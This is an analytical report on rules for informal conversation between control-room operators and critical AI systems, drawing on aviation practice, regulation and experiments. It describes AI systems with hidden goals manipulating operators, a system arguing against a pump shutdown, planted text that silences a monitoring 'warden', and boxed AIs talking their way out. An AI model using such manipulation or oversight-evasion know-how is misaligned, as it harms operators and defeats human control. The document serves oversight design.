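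Surgery has been slower than aviation and nuclear power to adopt such protocols, according to *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery*. The paper cites an analysis of legal claims in which about 85% of the harm from communication failures involved speech and 4% involved writing. Surgical teams probably speak far more than they write, so these figures don't show that writing is safer.

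Read-back works for any sentence, so a speaker can describe an unusual event without fitting it to a set phrase. Its main drawback is the time it takes. A long description of an unfamiliar fault is also hard to repeat accurately, and the listener may repeat only the part that sounded familiar and leave out the detail that made the fault unusual.

A more basic limit is that read-back checks only whether a message was received correctly, not whether it was right. If the supervisor names the wrong valve, the technician can repeat it perfectly and both will feel reassured. Read-back therefore offers little protection against a persuasive false recommendation.

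### Data-link messages

Controllers and pilots can also exchange text through controller–pilot data link communications, which airlines use especially over oceans. The sender picks a standard message, such as an instruction to climb, and fills in the altitude. The pilot answers with a set reply, such as "WILCO" (will comply) or "UNABLE."

Text messages between controllers and pilots avoid problems with poor radio reception and accents. A controller's message also goes to only one aircraft, so another crew with a similar call sign is less likely to act on it. But pilots can't overhear what controllers are telling other aircraft nearby, and neither side can hear stress in the other's voice.

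When a pilot repeats an altitude aloud, the controller can check whether the pilot heard the right number. If the pilot instead presses a button to send the set reply "WILCO", the controller can't tell whether the pilot misread the message. Similarly, a single click to approve an AI agent's command doesn't show whether the operator read it correctly.

If no standard message fits, pilots can type free text or switch to the radio. Radio is usually better in an emergency, because typing is slow and the other side may not see the message immediately. The designers of data link could keep the set of messages narrow partly because pilots still had an open channel.

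### What these rules leave free

The table shows what each practice restricts and what it leaves to the people involved.

| Practice | What it restricts | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Sterile flight deck rule | Off-task talk during critical phases | Any topic at other times, and the wording of task communication |
| Standard phrases | Wording of radio messages | Plain language when no phrase fits, and talk inside the cockpit |
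| Read-back and three-way communication | The steps for confirming an instruction | Topic, and most wording |
| Data-link messages | Form of text messages | Free text and radio for unusual events |

Of the four features of conversation, these rules limit topic and form, but they barely limit tone and don't limit memory. Two pilots can be old friends who joke throughout the cruise and remember their conversations from earlier flights.

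That makes sense for colleagues who normally share an interest in landing safely. The rules protect them against distraction and misunderstanding, but not against deliberate deception. An AI system could deliberately mislead an operator while obeying every rule, by staying on task, using approved wording and waiting for the operator to repeat its false advice. Aviation's rules are therefore a good model for reducing distraction, but prison rules are a better model for preventing manipulation.

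### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act regulates how people oversee "high-risk" AI systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them.

Under the article, overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. This applies particularly when a system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision. A conversational assistant that advised control-room staff on safety decisions could easily count as high-risk, but a tool that only searched old records might not.

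These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, including those in critical infrastructure, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so it will not govern most of the military tools described earlier.

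Article 14 doesn't mention informal conversation. Either a chatty assistant or a two-button interface could comply, as long as it let overseers do their job. The article's focus on awareness is also a weakness, because general warnings seemed to do little to protect people in the shopping experiment.

Two other parts of the Act are more relevant to informal conversation. Article 5 prohibits AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. This could cover a system built to mislead its operators, but it doesn't restrict ordinary friendliness. Article 50 requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, which control-room staff would already know.

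### Guidance for aviation, industry and generative AI

Aviation has the most detailed guidance on talking to machines. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on machine learning that distinguishes natural language from "procedural language," which has a fixed syntax. Under its guidance, a system that takes spoken natural language should acknowledge what the user intends, resolve misunderstandings, and not interfere with the user's other communications or activities. It should also be able to switch between the two kinds of language depending on the situation and how well the dialogue is going.

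These provisions apply the logic of read-back and the sterile flight deck to software. The paper also includes guidance for developers to ensure that a system doesn't create attachment or manipulate its users. This comes closer to a rule on rapport than anything in Article 14, but it doesn't tell pilots which topics they may discuss with a system or when.

Factories and power plants have less detailed advice. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise keeping people responsible for safety and warn that staff who depend on AI may lose manual skills. They also say that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions in these settings, but that advice doesn't cover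 what an operator may say to a model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology addresses the social side of the problem most directly. Its 2024 profile of generative AI risks warns that people may inappropriately treat these systems as human, and groups this risk with automation bias, overreliance and "emotional entanglement." The profile is voluntary and covers every use of generative AI, so it sets no rule for control rooms.

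None of these documents directly addresses informal conversation between an operator and a critical AI system, so an employer that wants a rule has to write its own. Aviation's experience suggests that the rule should be as clear about which questions remain welcome as about which talk is prohibited.

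## What do restricted interfaces look like, and what do they cost?

Restricted interfaces range from forms with fixed questions to recorded or monitored open chat. Stricter designs give a system fewer chances to persuade the operator, but they make it harder to ask about unforeseen problems. A promising compromise is to let operators ask anything but limit how the system replies. Operators seem to gain most from asking their own questions, and the system influences them mostly through long answers.

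Most of the relevant experiments test a single feature, such as a warning or a compulsory pause, on members of the public. They are weaker evidence of how a complete interface would work in a control room.

### The range of designs

The table runs from the strictest design to the loosest.

| Design | Topic | Form | Tone | Memory | Main danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions, structured answers | Limited | Limited for both sides | Limited | Usually limited | Persuasion and rapport |
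| Free questions, answers in a set format with source links | Partly limited | Limited for the system only | Limited | Optional | Persuasion and unnoticed errors |
| Free conversation in a neutral tone, without memory | Free | Free | Limited | Limited | Rapport and misuse of stored details |
| Free conversation at quiet times only | Limited at busy times | Free | Free | Free | Distraction |
| Free conversation only for staff who can't approve actions | Free | Free | Free | Free | Manipulation of the person who approves |
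| Open conversation that someone records or monitors | Free | Free | Free | Free | Manipulation that goes unnoticed |

An employer can combine these designs. A plant could record every exchange, wipe the system's memory each night, and still let operators ask whatever they like.

### Fixed questions and structured answers

In a very strict design, the operator picks a question from a list and the system fills in set fields, such as a reading, its limit and the relevant procedure. Air traffic controllers' data-link messages work similarly. The system can't flatter the operator, argue at length or make small talk. An old proposal in AI safety goes further and would restrict a powerful AI to very limited answers, such as "yes" or "no", so that it has little room to influence anyone.

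A short answer can still mislead, depending on its wording. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, people kept to their original, unbiased decisions.

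This suggests that a form should show what the system has detected but not recommend a response. But if the flags barely changed decisions, they might also do little good when the system is right and the operator is wrong. An operator who can already judge the situation would lose little without a recommendation, but one facing an unfamiliar fault may need it.

### Free questions, limited answers

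A looser design lets the operator type any question but restricts the reply to a set format, such as a table of records with a link to each source. EPRI's troubleshooting chatbot, TroubleBot, partly works this way.

In the persuasion experiments, the AI's advantage came mainly from the number of claims it could make. A word limit would therefore reduce the danger of the AI persuading operators, but wouldn't remove it, because an AI held to roughly human length and speed was still about as persuasive as coached debaters. Limiting the system to a table of records would give it even less room to argue, though it could still leave out an important record.

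Open questions can also help people check their own thinking. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany described forming their own view of a case, then asking a language model what they had missed. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The interviews can't show whether the trainees resisted persuasion. But a list of other possible diagnoses, with the evidence for each, would answer their question without a persuasive essay.

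Source links help only if people use them, and even a little effort can put them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people doing an annotation task were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from AI when doing so took extra effort. An interface therefore encourages overreliance if operators can accept advice with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it. Links should open at the exact passage, and rejecting a recommendation should take no more clicks than accepting it.

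### One pump alarm, handled two ways

Suppose a high-temperature alarm goes off at 4 a.m. for a bearing on cooling pump 2. Pump 3 is on standby.

With a fixed form, the operator selects the alarm and sees that the bearing is at 84°C, above the 80°C limit, and that the temperature has been rising for five hours. The form links to the procedure, which is to start pump 3, stop pump 2 and inspect the bearing. This takes about a minute.

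With open chat, the operator asks whether anyone has worked on pump 2 recently, and the system finds that a maintenance crew greased its bearings the previous evening. The operator then asks about other pumps and learns that the crew also greased pump 3. Too much grease can make a bearing overheat, so pump 3 may develop the same problem soon after it starts. The operator sends a technician to check it before relying on it. The form has no question about recent work on other pumps, so an operator using it would have switched to pump 3 without this check.

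Now suppose the crew used the right amount of grease and the bearing on pump 2 is failing. In the chat, the system explains that temperatures often rise after greasing and settle within a day, and it recommends waiting. It cites the maintenance record and the manufacturer's manual, and both are genuine. The operator would rather not switch pumps in the middle of the night, finds the explanation sensible and waits, and the bearing seizes. With the form, which has no field for a reason to ignore the alarm, the operator would have followed the procedure and stopped the pump in time.

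The operator might see the same explanation if the system had made an honest mistake, if it was trying to avoid a shutdown that would interrupt its task, or if an outsider had planted a false maintenance record.

| What is really wrong | Fixed form | Open chat |
|---|---|---|
| Both pumps have too much grease | Sends the operator to a standby pump with the same fault | Lets the operator discover the shared cause |
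| The bearing is failing, but the system blames the grease | Leaves the procedure in force | May persuade the operator to wait |
| The temperature sensor is faulty | Shows the false reading | Also shows it, but lets the operator ask about other sensors |

An interface that allows free questions but limits the answers would do fairly well in all three cases. The operator could ask about recent work and get the maintenance records for both pumps, but the system would not argue for waiting. An experienced operator would probably see what the records implied, but a new one might not know that grease can overheat a bearing and would have to ask a colleague.

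A plant that keeps open chat could instead limit what the operator may do because of it. The operator could add a precaution, such as checking pump 3 first, because of something the system wrote, but couldn't skip a required step unless someone who hadn't read the chat agreed. This would preserve the benefit when the operator adds a useful precaution and prevent much of the harm when the operator wants to skip a necessary step. It would be less useful where the precaution is itself dangerous, such as an unnecessary emergency shutdown.

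### Neutral tone and no memory

Some designs let operators talk about any topic in any form but remove the features most likely to build rapport. The system doesn't use the operator's name, praise the operator's questions or claim to have feelings, and it starts each shift without a record of earlier chats.

One argument for a neutral tone is that training a model to be warm may make it less accurate. The evidence that friendliness itself makes people check its answers less is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) adds weak evidence about flattery and claims of human experience. In the study, 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that steered them at ten set points. They accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with flattery and 73% of those that came with a claim to a memory or physical sensation, such as remembering the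 smell of bread.

These figures don't show that flattery or human-like claims caused people to agree. The suggestions differed, and people might have accepted many of them without the flattery. It is clearer that people rarely objected. They could flag any message as manipulative, but they flagged only 4% of the flattering ones. A plant that relied on operators to report flattery would probably receive few reports.

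Wiping the memory removes personal details that someone could steal or exploit and stops planted text from affecting later shifts. It also removes useful information. If the night operator spends two hours ruling out causes of a vibration, the morning operator may have to start again.

A plant can avoid most of this loss by keeping the system's memory of the equipment but not of the operator. The night operator could write a short handover note for the system to read the next morning, and everything else would disappear from its memory. Writing the note takes time, and a tired operator may leave out an important detail. If the system drafts the note instead, someone has to check it.

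### Limits on when, and on who

A plant could allow free conversation during steady operation and require a fixed format during start-ups, shutdowns and alarms, much as airlines restrict talk below 10,000 feet. Limited evidence suggests that bad advice does more damage when people are rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how AI advice affects judgements in pathology. People's errors seemed more severe under time pressure, but they didn't switch from a right judgement to the AI's wrong one more often. These switches made up only about 7% of the relevant decisions, so the study may have been too small to detect a difference in how often they occurred.

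Unforeseen faults tend to cause alarms, so a limit that applies during alarms would prevent operators from asking open questions just when those questions might be most useful. A better rule might restrict the system's replies during an alarm but not the operator's questions. The operator could still ask what had changed on pump 2 without having to read 300 words of explanation while deciding what to do.

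Another option is to let one engineer talk freely with the system while a colleague who doesn't use the chat approves or rejects its actions. The system then has no direct way to persuade the person who decides.

The system can still influence the approver indirectly, because the engineer may repeat its argument, and a colleague may be more convincing than a chatbot. The engineer should therefore pass on the readings and records first, and the approver should form a view before hearing any explanation. This arrangement needs two qualified people on every shift. A plant with only one operator at night would have to call someone in or use a remote approver, who can't see or hear the equipment.

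### Recorded and monitored conversation

The least restrictive design allows open conversation and records it. A log helps investigators and may discourage staff from breaking rules, but it doesn't stop an operator from acting on a misleading message. A second AI model that reads the conversation as it happens might prevent that.

Wachowiak and colleagues call such a model a "warden". It reads the whole exchange but can't see the assistant's private reasoning or block messages. After each message from the assistant, it either stays silent or sends private advice to the user. Its warnings cut the success rate of assistants with hidden goals by 35 percentage points.

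The effect varied by task. Success fell by 45 percentage points when the assistant was promoting an investment fund, 39 points when it was seeking access to files and 38 points when it was promoting a risky business strategy. In the hiring task it fell by 19 points, which could be due to chance. Steering someone towards a job candidate looks much like an ordinary discussion of the candidates, and a misleading diagnosis may look like ordinary technical discussion, so control rooms may be one of the harder settings for a warden.

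Wachowiak and colleagues also ran about 16,000 simulated conversations in which language models played the users. Assistants with hidden goals succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with one as capable as the assistant. A weak, cheap warden may therefore provide most of the protection that a more capable one does. But the simulated users didn't predict people's behavior well, so this result needs to be confirmed with people.

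A warden that reads only the conversation may detect pressure or one-sided arguments, but it can't verify a gauge reading mentioned there. It also reads any text an outsider inserts in the chat, which could include instructions to stay silent. Separate access to plant data would help it check readings, but the risk of inserted instructions is a reason not to rely on the warden alone.

False alarms could be the biggest drawback, given the 8.6-point drop in right choices with honest assistants. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attempt at manipulation. In 100,000 conversations, the warnings would stop 35 of the 100 attempts. In the other 99,900 conversations, they would turn people away from the right choice about 8,600 times. At those rates, the warden does more good than harm only if a successful manipulation is at least 245 times as harmful as a missed right choice. That could easily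 be true of opening a reactor's relief valve, but not of reordering spare parts.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a similar monitor, which appeared as a cartoon dog beside the chat and barked when it detected manipulation. They compared five groups of 30 people.

| Group | Steered suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% |
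| Warning during the chat, which people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, which required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible warning produced significantly different results from no help. In one choice, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Half the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who got dismissible warnings.

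The dog also barked at about four of the 18 messages in which the researchers had planned no manipulation. At that rate, a plant's monitor would raise six or seven false alarms per shift for an operator who received 30 ordinary replies. The participants used the tool for well under an hour, so the experiment can't show how soon operators would start to ignore its warnings. A plant would probably need to limit warnings to actions that could cause serious damage.

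### Making people decide first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they accept advice. The best-known test is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 75% of the time.

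Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows the results for finding the right ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
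| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on questions where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people seem to have found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and about 67% with forcing. The designs therefore seem to have replaced some overreliance with underreliance, which would be worthwhile in work where accepting wrong advice does far more damage than rejecting correct advice.

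The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a simple delay. On a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement, overreliance fell slightly, and the drop could be due to chance.

Later evidence gives more reason for caution. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people changed 94 of their 203 right answers to wrong ones. Everyone answered alone first, so the study can't show whether doing so helped, but it clearly didn't stop people from abandoning right answers. The people who judged loan applicants and the students who talked with an adviser had also answered first, and many of them still accepted wrong advice.

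The order may matter little for trained staff too. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed cases with a specially adapted chatbot. Those who consulted it first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. These are overall scores, so they don't show which order worked better when the chatbot was wrong.

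Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the effect of biased AI advice on 373 people's judgements about the risk of violence in psychiatry. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that some studies found forcing made automation bias worse.

In the experiment with the barking dog, requiring a written reply to each warning gave no detectable benefit over letting people dismiss it. The software accepted any reply, so people could have typed a single letter and carried on. An operator who has to justify every approval might similarly paste the same sentence each time.

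Deciding first still has the practical advantage of leaving a record. If an operator writes "failing bearing, switch pumps" and then changes to "wait" after reading the chat, the software can detect the change and ask a colleague to review it. Without the first answer, nobody would know that the system had changed the operator's mind. To keep the burden low, a plant could require a first answer only for decisions that are hard to reverse. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest using the most effective designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

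### Approving plans instead of steps

An AI agent can ask its user to approve each command or a whole plan. Users of Claude Code reject plans much more often than single commands. There are good reasons why they might review plans better, but the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that they do.

Approving a whole plan gives the operator more time per decision than approving each command. If an agent needs 40 commands and the operator has ten minutes, approving each one leaves 15 seconds per command, whereas the operator can spend all ten minutes on a single plan. The operator also makes one decision instead of 40, so approval is less likely to become a reflex.

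A plan can also reveal a danger that no single step shows. Suppose an agent is preparing pump 2 for inspection. One step starts pump 3, and a later step closes a valve to isolate pump 2. Each step looks routine, but the valve also supplies pump 3, so together they would leave the plant without cooling. An operator who sees both steps at once is more likely to notice the problem, especially if the plan lists its assumptions, such as that pump 3 has its own supply.

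*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions about assumptions help people review plans. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step, a second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

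People who examined the assumptions missed errors least often, and people who considered changes missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. It is therefore easy to read too much into the abstract's conclusion that questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, those questions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. Participants found the questions about changes more helpful, so operators' preferences may be a poor guide to which questions work.

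The experiment didn't compare plans with step-by-step approval, so the case for plans still rests mostly on the reasoning above. Plans also have a weakness that commands don't, because a step described as "isolate pump 2" may be carried out with a command that closes the wrong valve. Ordinary software, separate from the agent, should check that each command matches the approved plan and stop the agent if one doesn't. Approval should also lapse if conditions change, and steps that can't be undone should need separate approval when the agent reaches them.

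### Lost information and slower work

Restrictions do the most harm when something happens that the designers didn't expect. If a form has no question about recent maintenance, the operator won't see the shared cause of the pump fault. The system may also be unable to report something useful, such as a missing log, because the form has no field for it.

A free-text field for anything the form leaves out would solve part of this problem. It would also give the system a little room to persuade operators, so the plant could keep the field short and display it separately from the readings. Engineers could review what operators and the system write there and add questions to the form.

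Fixed formats can be as fast as free chat, or faster. Free chat took longer than a dashboard in the loan experiment, and it saved factory managers time only on the simplest task. For a familiar alarm, a good form may be the quickest option. When no question on the form fits, the operator has to search the records by hand or telephone a specialist, which could take far longer than asking the system. Aviation keeps free text and radio available alongside standard messages for such cases. A control room could let operators switch to open chat during an unforeseen event, with a colleague on the line and a log of the exchange.

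### Workarounds

Staff may also avoid an interface they find too restrictive. In the meal experiment, people handled wrong advice best when using the designs they liked and trusted least, and Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist such designs.

Many users of coding agents approve commands automatically or bypass permission checks. Operators of critical systems usually can't loosen their own checks, so they might turn to an unapproved chatbot on a personal phone instead.

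Using a public chatbot could be worse than allowing chat on the plant's own system. An operator who photographs a pump alarm and sends it to a public chatbot gets an answer from a model without access to the plant's maintenance records. The plant has no log of the exchange, no warden monitors it, and information about the plant's equipment has left the site. If the advice is wrong, the operator has a reason to hide its source.

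An unapproved chatbot on an operator's phone is less dangerous in one respect, because it can't operate the plant's equipment. But the operator can, and may act on the chatbot's advice. Banning phones in the control room would make the chatbot harder to use without giving operators another way to get answers. They have less reason to use an unapproved chatbot if the approved system accepts any question about the plant, even if its answers are brief and plain.

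Employers can look for signs of this problem without searching anyone's phone. If operators ask the approved system fewer questions after a new restriction, they may have become more efficient, or they may be asking elsewhere. Anonymous surveys and conversations with shift supervisors could help show which. An employer could also test a restriction on a few shifts first and ask operators to note each question they wanted to ask but couldn't.

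## When do the gains of conversation outweigh its risks?

The gains of informal conversation with a critical AI system outweigh its risks if the extra errors it helps operators catch would do more harm than the extra manipulation it makes possible. This could be the case for an engineer who only researches faults but not for a colleague in the same room who approves the system's actions. No experiment seems to have measured both effects in a real control room, so any rule rests partly on guesses.

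An employer could allow informal conversation freely, forbid it, allow it only in quiet phases of work, or allow it only to staff who can't approve the system's actions.

### Allowing it freely

Nobody can list in advance every question an operator will need to ask. If informal conversation is allowed, an operator with a vague worry can raise it without first deciding whether it is part of the task.

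Some engineers want much more natural language in control rooms, though none seems to defend small talk. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) argues that control rooms "can greatly benefit" from language models, which could act as tutors that advise operators and let them command many pieces of equipment at once. Before carrying out a command, the system would state how it had interpreted the request, highlight the intended action on the display and wait for confirmation.

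*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a language model that used 31 simultaneous measurements to determine that power output was zero because the control rods were fully inserted, not because equipment had failed. According to the paper, the natural-language interface also reduces operators' mental load. But the example doesn't show that an operator would notice if the model's diagnosis were wrong.

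Both papers support unscripted communication about the task, which a plant could allow while discouraging personal remarks. The strongest objection to also allowing open chat is that the system could then argue as well as inform, and AI has persuaded people mainly through long replies full of claims.

### Forbidding it

A ban makes most sense for a system that may be both hostile and very persuasive. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered how developers could safely test an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose motives they don't know. An AGI is an AI about as capable as people across most tasks. They suggested that past some level of intelligence, an untrusted AGI shouldn't have two-way conversations with people, and that at a higher level still, developers should handle even its log files with great care.

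Their evidence was a role-play in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, talked the people guarding him into letting him out, even though they had a financial incentive to refuse. Others later repeated the result. A few informal games between people are weak evidence about AI. The large persuasion experiments are better evidence, but they didn't test trained operators.

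Support for a ban in today's control rooms is weaker. *NuHF Claw* (2026) warns that unconstrained agents would bring "profound operational risks" to nuclear control rooms, partly because a model can invent plausible but unsafe steps. It proposes limits based on risk, not a ban on conversation. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, concludes that aviation needs neither personified nor emotional AI. It still expects the more autonomous assistants to need "a degree of rapport" with crews, meaning that they use terms and working practices the crew knows. An assistant could do this in a flat tone.

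The main objection to a ban is that it would make AI systems less useful. Babcock and colleagues accepted that limiting an AGI to multiple-choice answers would stop it from talking its way out, but thought this would "severely hamper" its usefulness and make it much harder to study.

A ban may also fail against misaligned systems, the ones that would justify it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites an argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned AI as an "oracle" that only answers questions doesn't guarantee much safety.

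### Allowing it only in quiet phases

No regulator or company seems to have adopted this rule for AI. The closest precedent is aviation's sterile flight deck rule. Researchers have started to study how an assistant's usefulness varies during a flight. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes an autumn 2025 simulator study in which 21 commercial pilots tried an assistant called AIR-DA, partly to find out what support it provides in different phases of flight.

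The rule is appealing because conversation seems to help operators most when they are bored and distract them most when they are busy. But operators may want help most when they are busy. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, air traffic controllers who tried a digital assistant for remote towers said they would probably use it when their workload was high. That assistant took over repetitive tasks, so their answer doesn't show that they would want to chat with it.

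### Allowing it only to staff who can't approve actions

If one engineer talks with the system and another approves its actions, persuading the first achieves nothing until that engineer convinces the second.

Current practice looks similar, but it mostly restricts the systems rather than the staff. The nuclear assistants have no access to plant controls. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from several countries' cybersecurity agencies, notes that companies typically use language models in their business networks, sometimes on data exported from the control network. It encourages plants to send data out to AI systems instead of giving them lasting access.

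An operator with full authority can still read an assistant's answer and act on it at the control panel. This may become more common as assistants become part of daily work. World Nuclear News reports that Neutron, the platform behind the NIVA assistant, can connect to a station's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. No organisation seems to have based permission to chat on whether an employee has the authority to approve actions.

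The strongest objection is that the approver may defer to the engineer. Someone who never uses the system also has little chance to learn where it tends to fail.

### A simple comparison

The choice between an open and a restricted interface can be written as an inequality. Conversation is worth allowing if:

N × (c1 − c2) × H > M × (s1 − s2) × K

The left side is the harm that conversation prevents in a year by helping operators catch errors. The right side is the harm it adds by making manipulation more likely to succeed. The values in the table are invented.

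| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Wrong outputs per year | 20 |
| c1 | Share of them that operators catch with an open interface | 0.55 |
| c2 | Share they catch with a restricted interface | 0.50 |
| H | Harm of a missed error | 1 |
| M | Attempts at manipulation per year | Unknown |
| s1 − s2 | How much more often an attempt succeeds with an open interface | 0.04 |
| K | Harm of a successful attempt | 100 |

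With these values, conversation helps operators catch one more error per year (20 × 0.05), which prevents 1 unit of harm. Each attempt at manipulation adds an expected 4 units of harm (0.04 × 100). The harm prevented equals the harm added when M is 0.25, or one attempt every four years. Conversation prevents a net 0.6 units of harm per year if the plant faces one attempt every ten years, but adds a net 3 units per year if it faces one every year.

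The result depends heavily on the alternative to open chat. Suppose the restricted interface accepts any question about the plant but limits the system's replies, and operators catch 54% of errors with it. Open chat then prevents only 0.2 more units of harm per year. If the other values stay the same, one attempt every 20 years would cancel that benefit. Small talk would have to help operators catch more errors than this interface does, and there is little evidence that it helps them catch errors at all.

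### When conversation loses on both counts

The calculation assumes that conversation helps operators catch errors. If it makes them check less, c1 falls below c2 and there is no longer a trade-off, because conversation does harm even if nobody attempts manipulation. With c1 at 0.45 and c2 still at 0.50, operators miss one more error per year, and any manipulation attempts add to that harm.

This could easily happen. In the loan experiment, overreliance was about 93% with free chat and 85% with a dashboard, so c1 was about 0.07 and c2 about 0.15. At those rates, operators at a plant with 20 wrong outputs a year would miss 1.6 more of them with chat than with a dashboard. Trained operators may do better, but employers have good reason to measure c1 and c2 before they estimate anything about manipulation.

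The formula leaves out some benefits of conversation, such as saving time and helping operators accept correct advice. Where rejecting correct advice does a lot of harm, these benefits could justify conversation even if operators catch fewer errors. An employer can add the value of these benefits to the left side of the formula.

### Authority, phase and how soon errors come to light

The next table shows how far the balance point moves when some of the invented values change. Conversation is worth allowing if attempts are rarer than the last column shows.

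| Situation | What changes | Balance point |
|---|---|---|
| Operator approves actions | Nothing | One attempt in 4 years |
| Engineer can't approve actions | K falls to 5 | Five attempts a year |
| Chat only in quiet phases, with half the attempts in busy ones | Benefit falls to 0.96, and only half the attempts meet an open interface | One attempt in about 2 years |
| Chat only in quiet phases, with every attempt in those phases | Benefit falls to 0.96 | One attempt in about 4 years |
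| Errors come to light quickly | H falls to 0.2 and K to 80 | One attempt in 16 years |

An operator's authority to approve actions makes the largest difference here because it limits what a successful manipulation can achieve. Engineers can also limit what operators with that authority can be manipulated into doing. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) proposes an assistant for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. At first it would only look up readings, alarm histories and documents. Later, staff with the right role could use it to run commands that engineers had approved in advance, with limits on the settings.

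The assistant would justify each proposed command in plain language, and the operator would have to confirm the command before it ran. The justification gives the assistant a chance to persuade the operator. But separate software would block any command that the detector's condition made unsafe, so a persuaded operator could do only limited damage.

The quiet-phase rows assume that 16 of the 20 wrong outputs come in quiet phases, where conversation raises the catch rate by 6 percentage points. The other four come in busy phases, where it adds only 1 point. Under these assumptions, limiting conversation to quiet phases keeps 96% of the benefit. The rule reduces the danger only if some attempts would otherwise come in busy phases, but a system could use a quiet phase tonight to argue for a step in tomorrow's start-up. The rule would lose much more of the benefit if open questions help most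 during alarms.

How quickly errors are discovered affects both kinds of harm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a CNN story by Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen reposted by the site nuclear-news, describes an error that nearly went unnoticed until it was too late. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked more closely at the report. They found that an analyst had written it with the help of AI, and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

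Missing that error could have been disastrous, so even a slightly better chance of catching it would have been valuable. But officials caught it by examining how the analyst had produced the report. More conversation with the chatbot might only have made the description of the cargo more convincing.

When staff can find and undo a mistake within an hour, a missed error does less harm, so there is less to gain from catching it through conversation. The harm from manipulation may not fall as much, because a manipulator has reason to choose an action that is hard to notice or reverse. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that it falls less. If both kinds of harm fell by the same proportion, the balance point wouldn't move.

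### Error, hostile aims and outsiders

If ordinary error is the only danger, M is zero and conversation is worth allowing whenever it raises the catch rate. Ordinary error may be almost the only danger for an assistant that searches a library of vetted documents.

A yearly rate of attempts means much less for a hostile system, which could behave well for years and mislead the operator only on the one decision that matters to it. Its chance of success is also hard to estimate. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that a sufficiently skilled oracle could trick or persuade the people controlling it into giving it more control. The paper models this by assuming that at least one of the answers available to the oracle would eventually lead to its release. This is a cautious assumption, not an estimate of how often people would give in.

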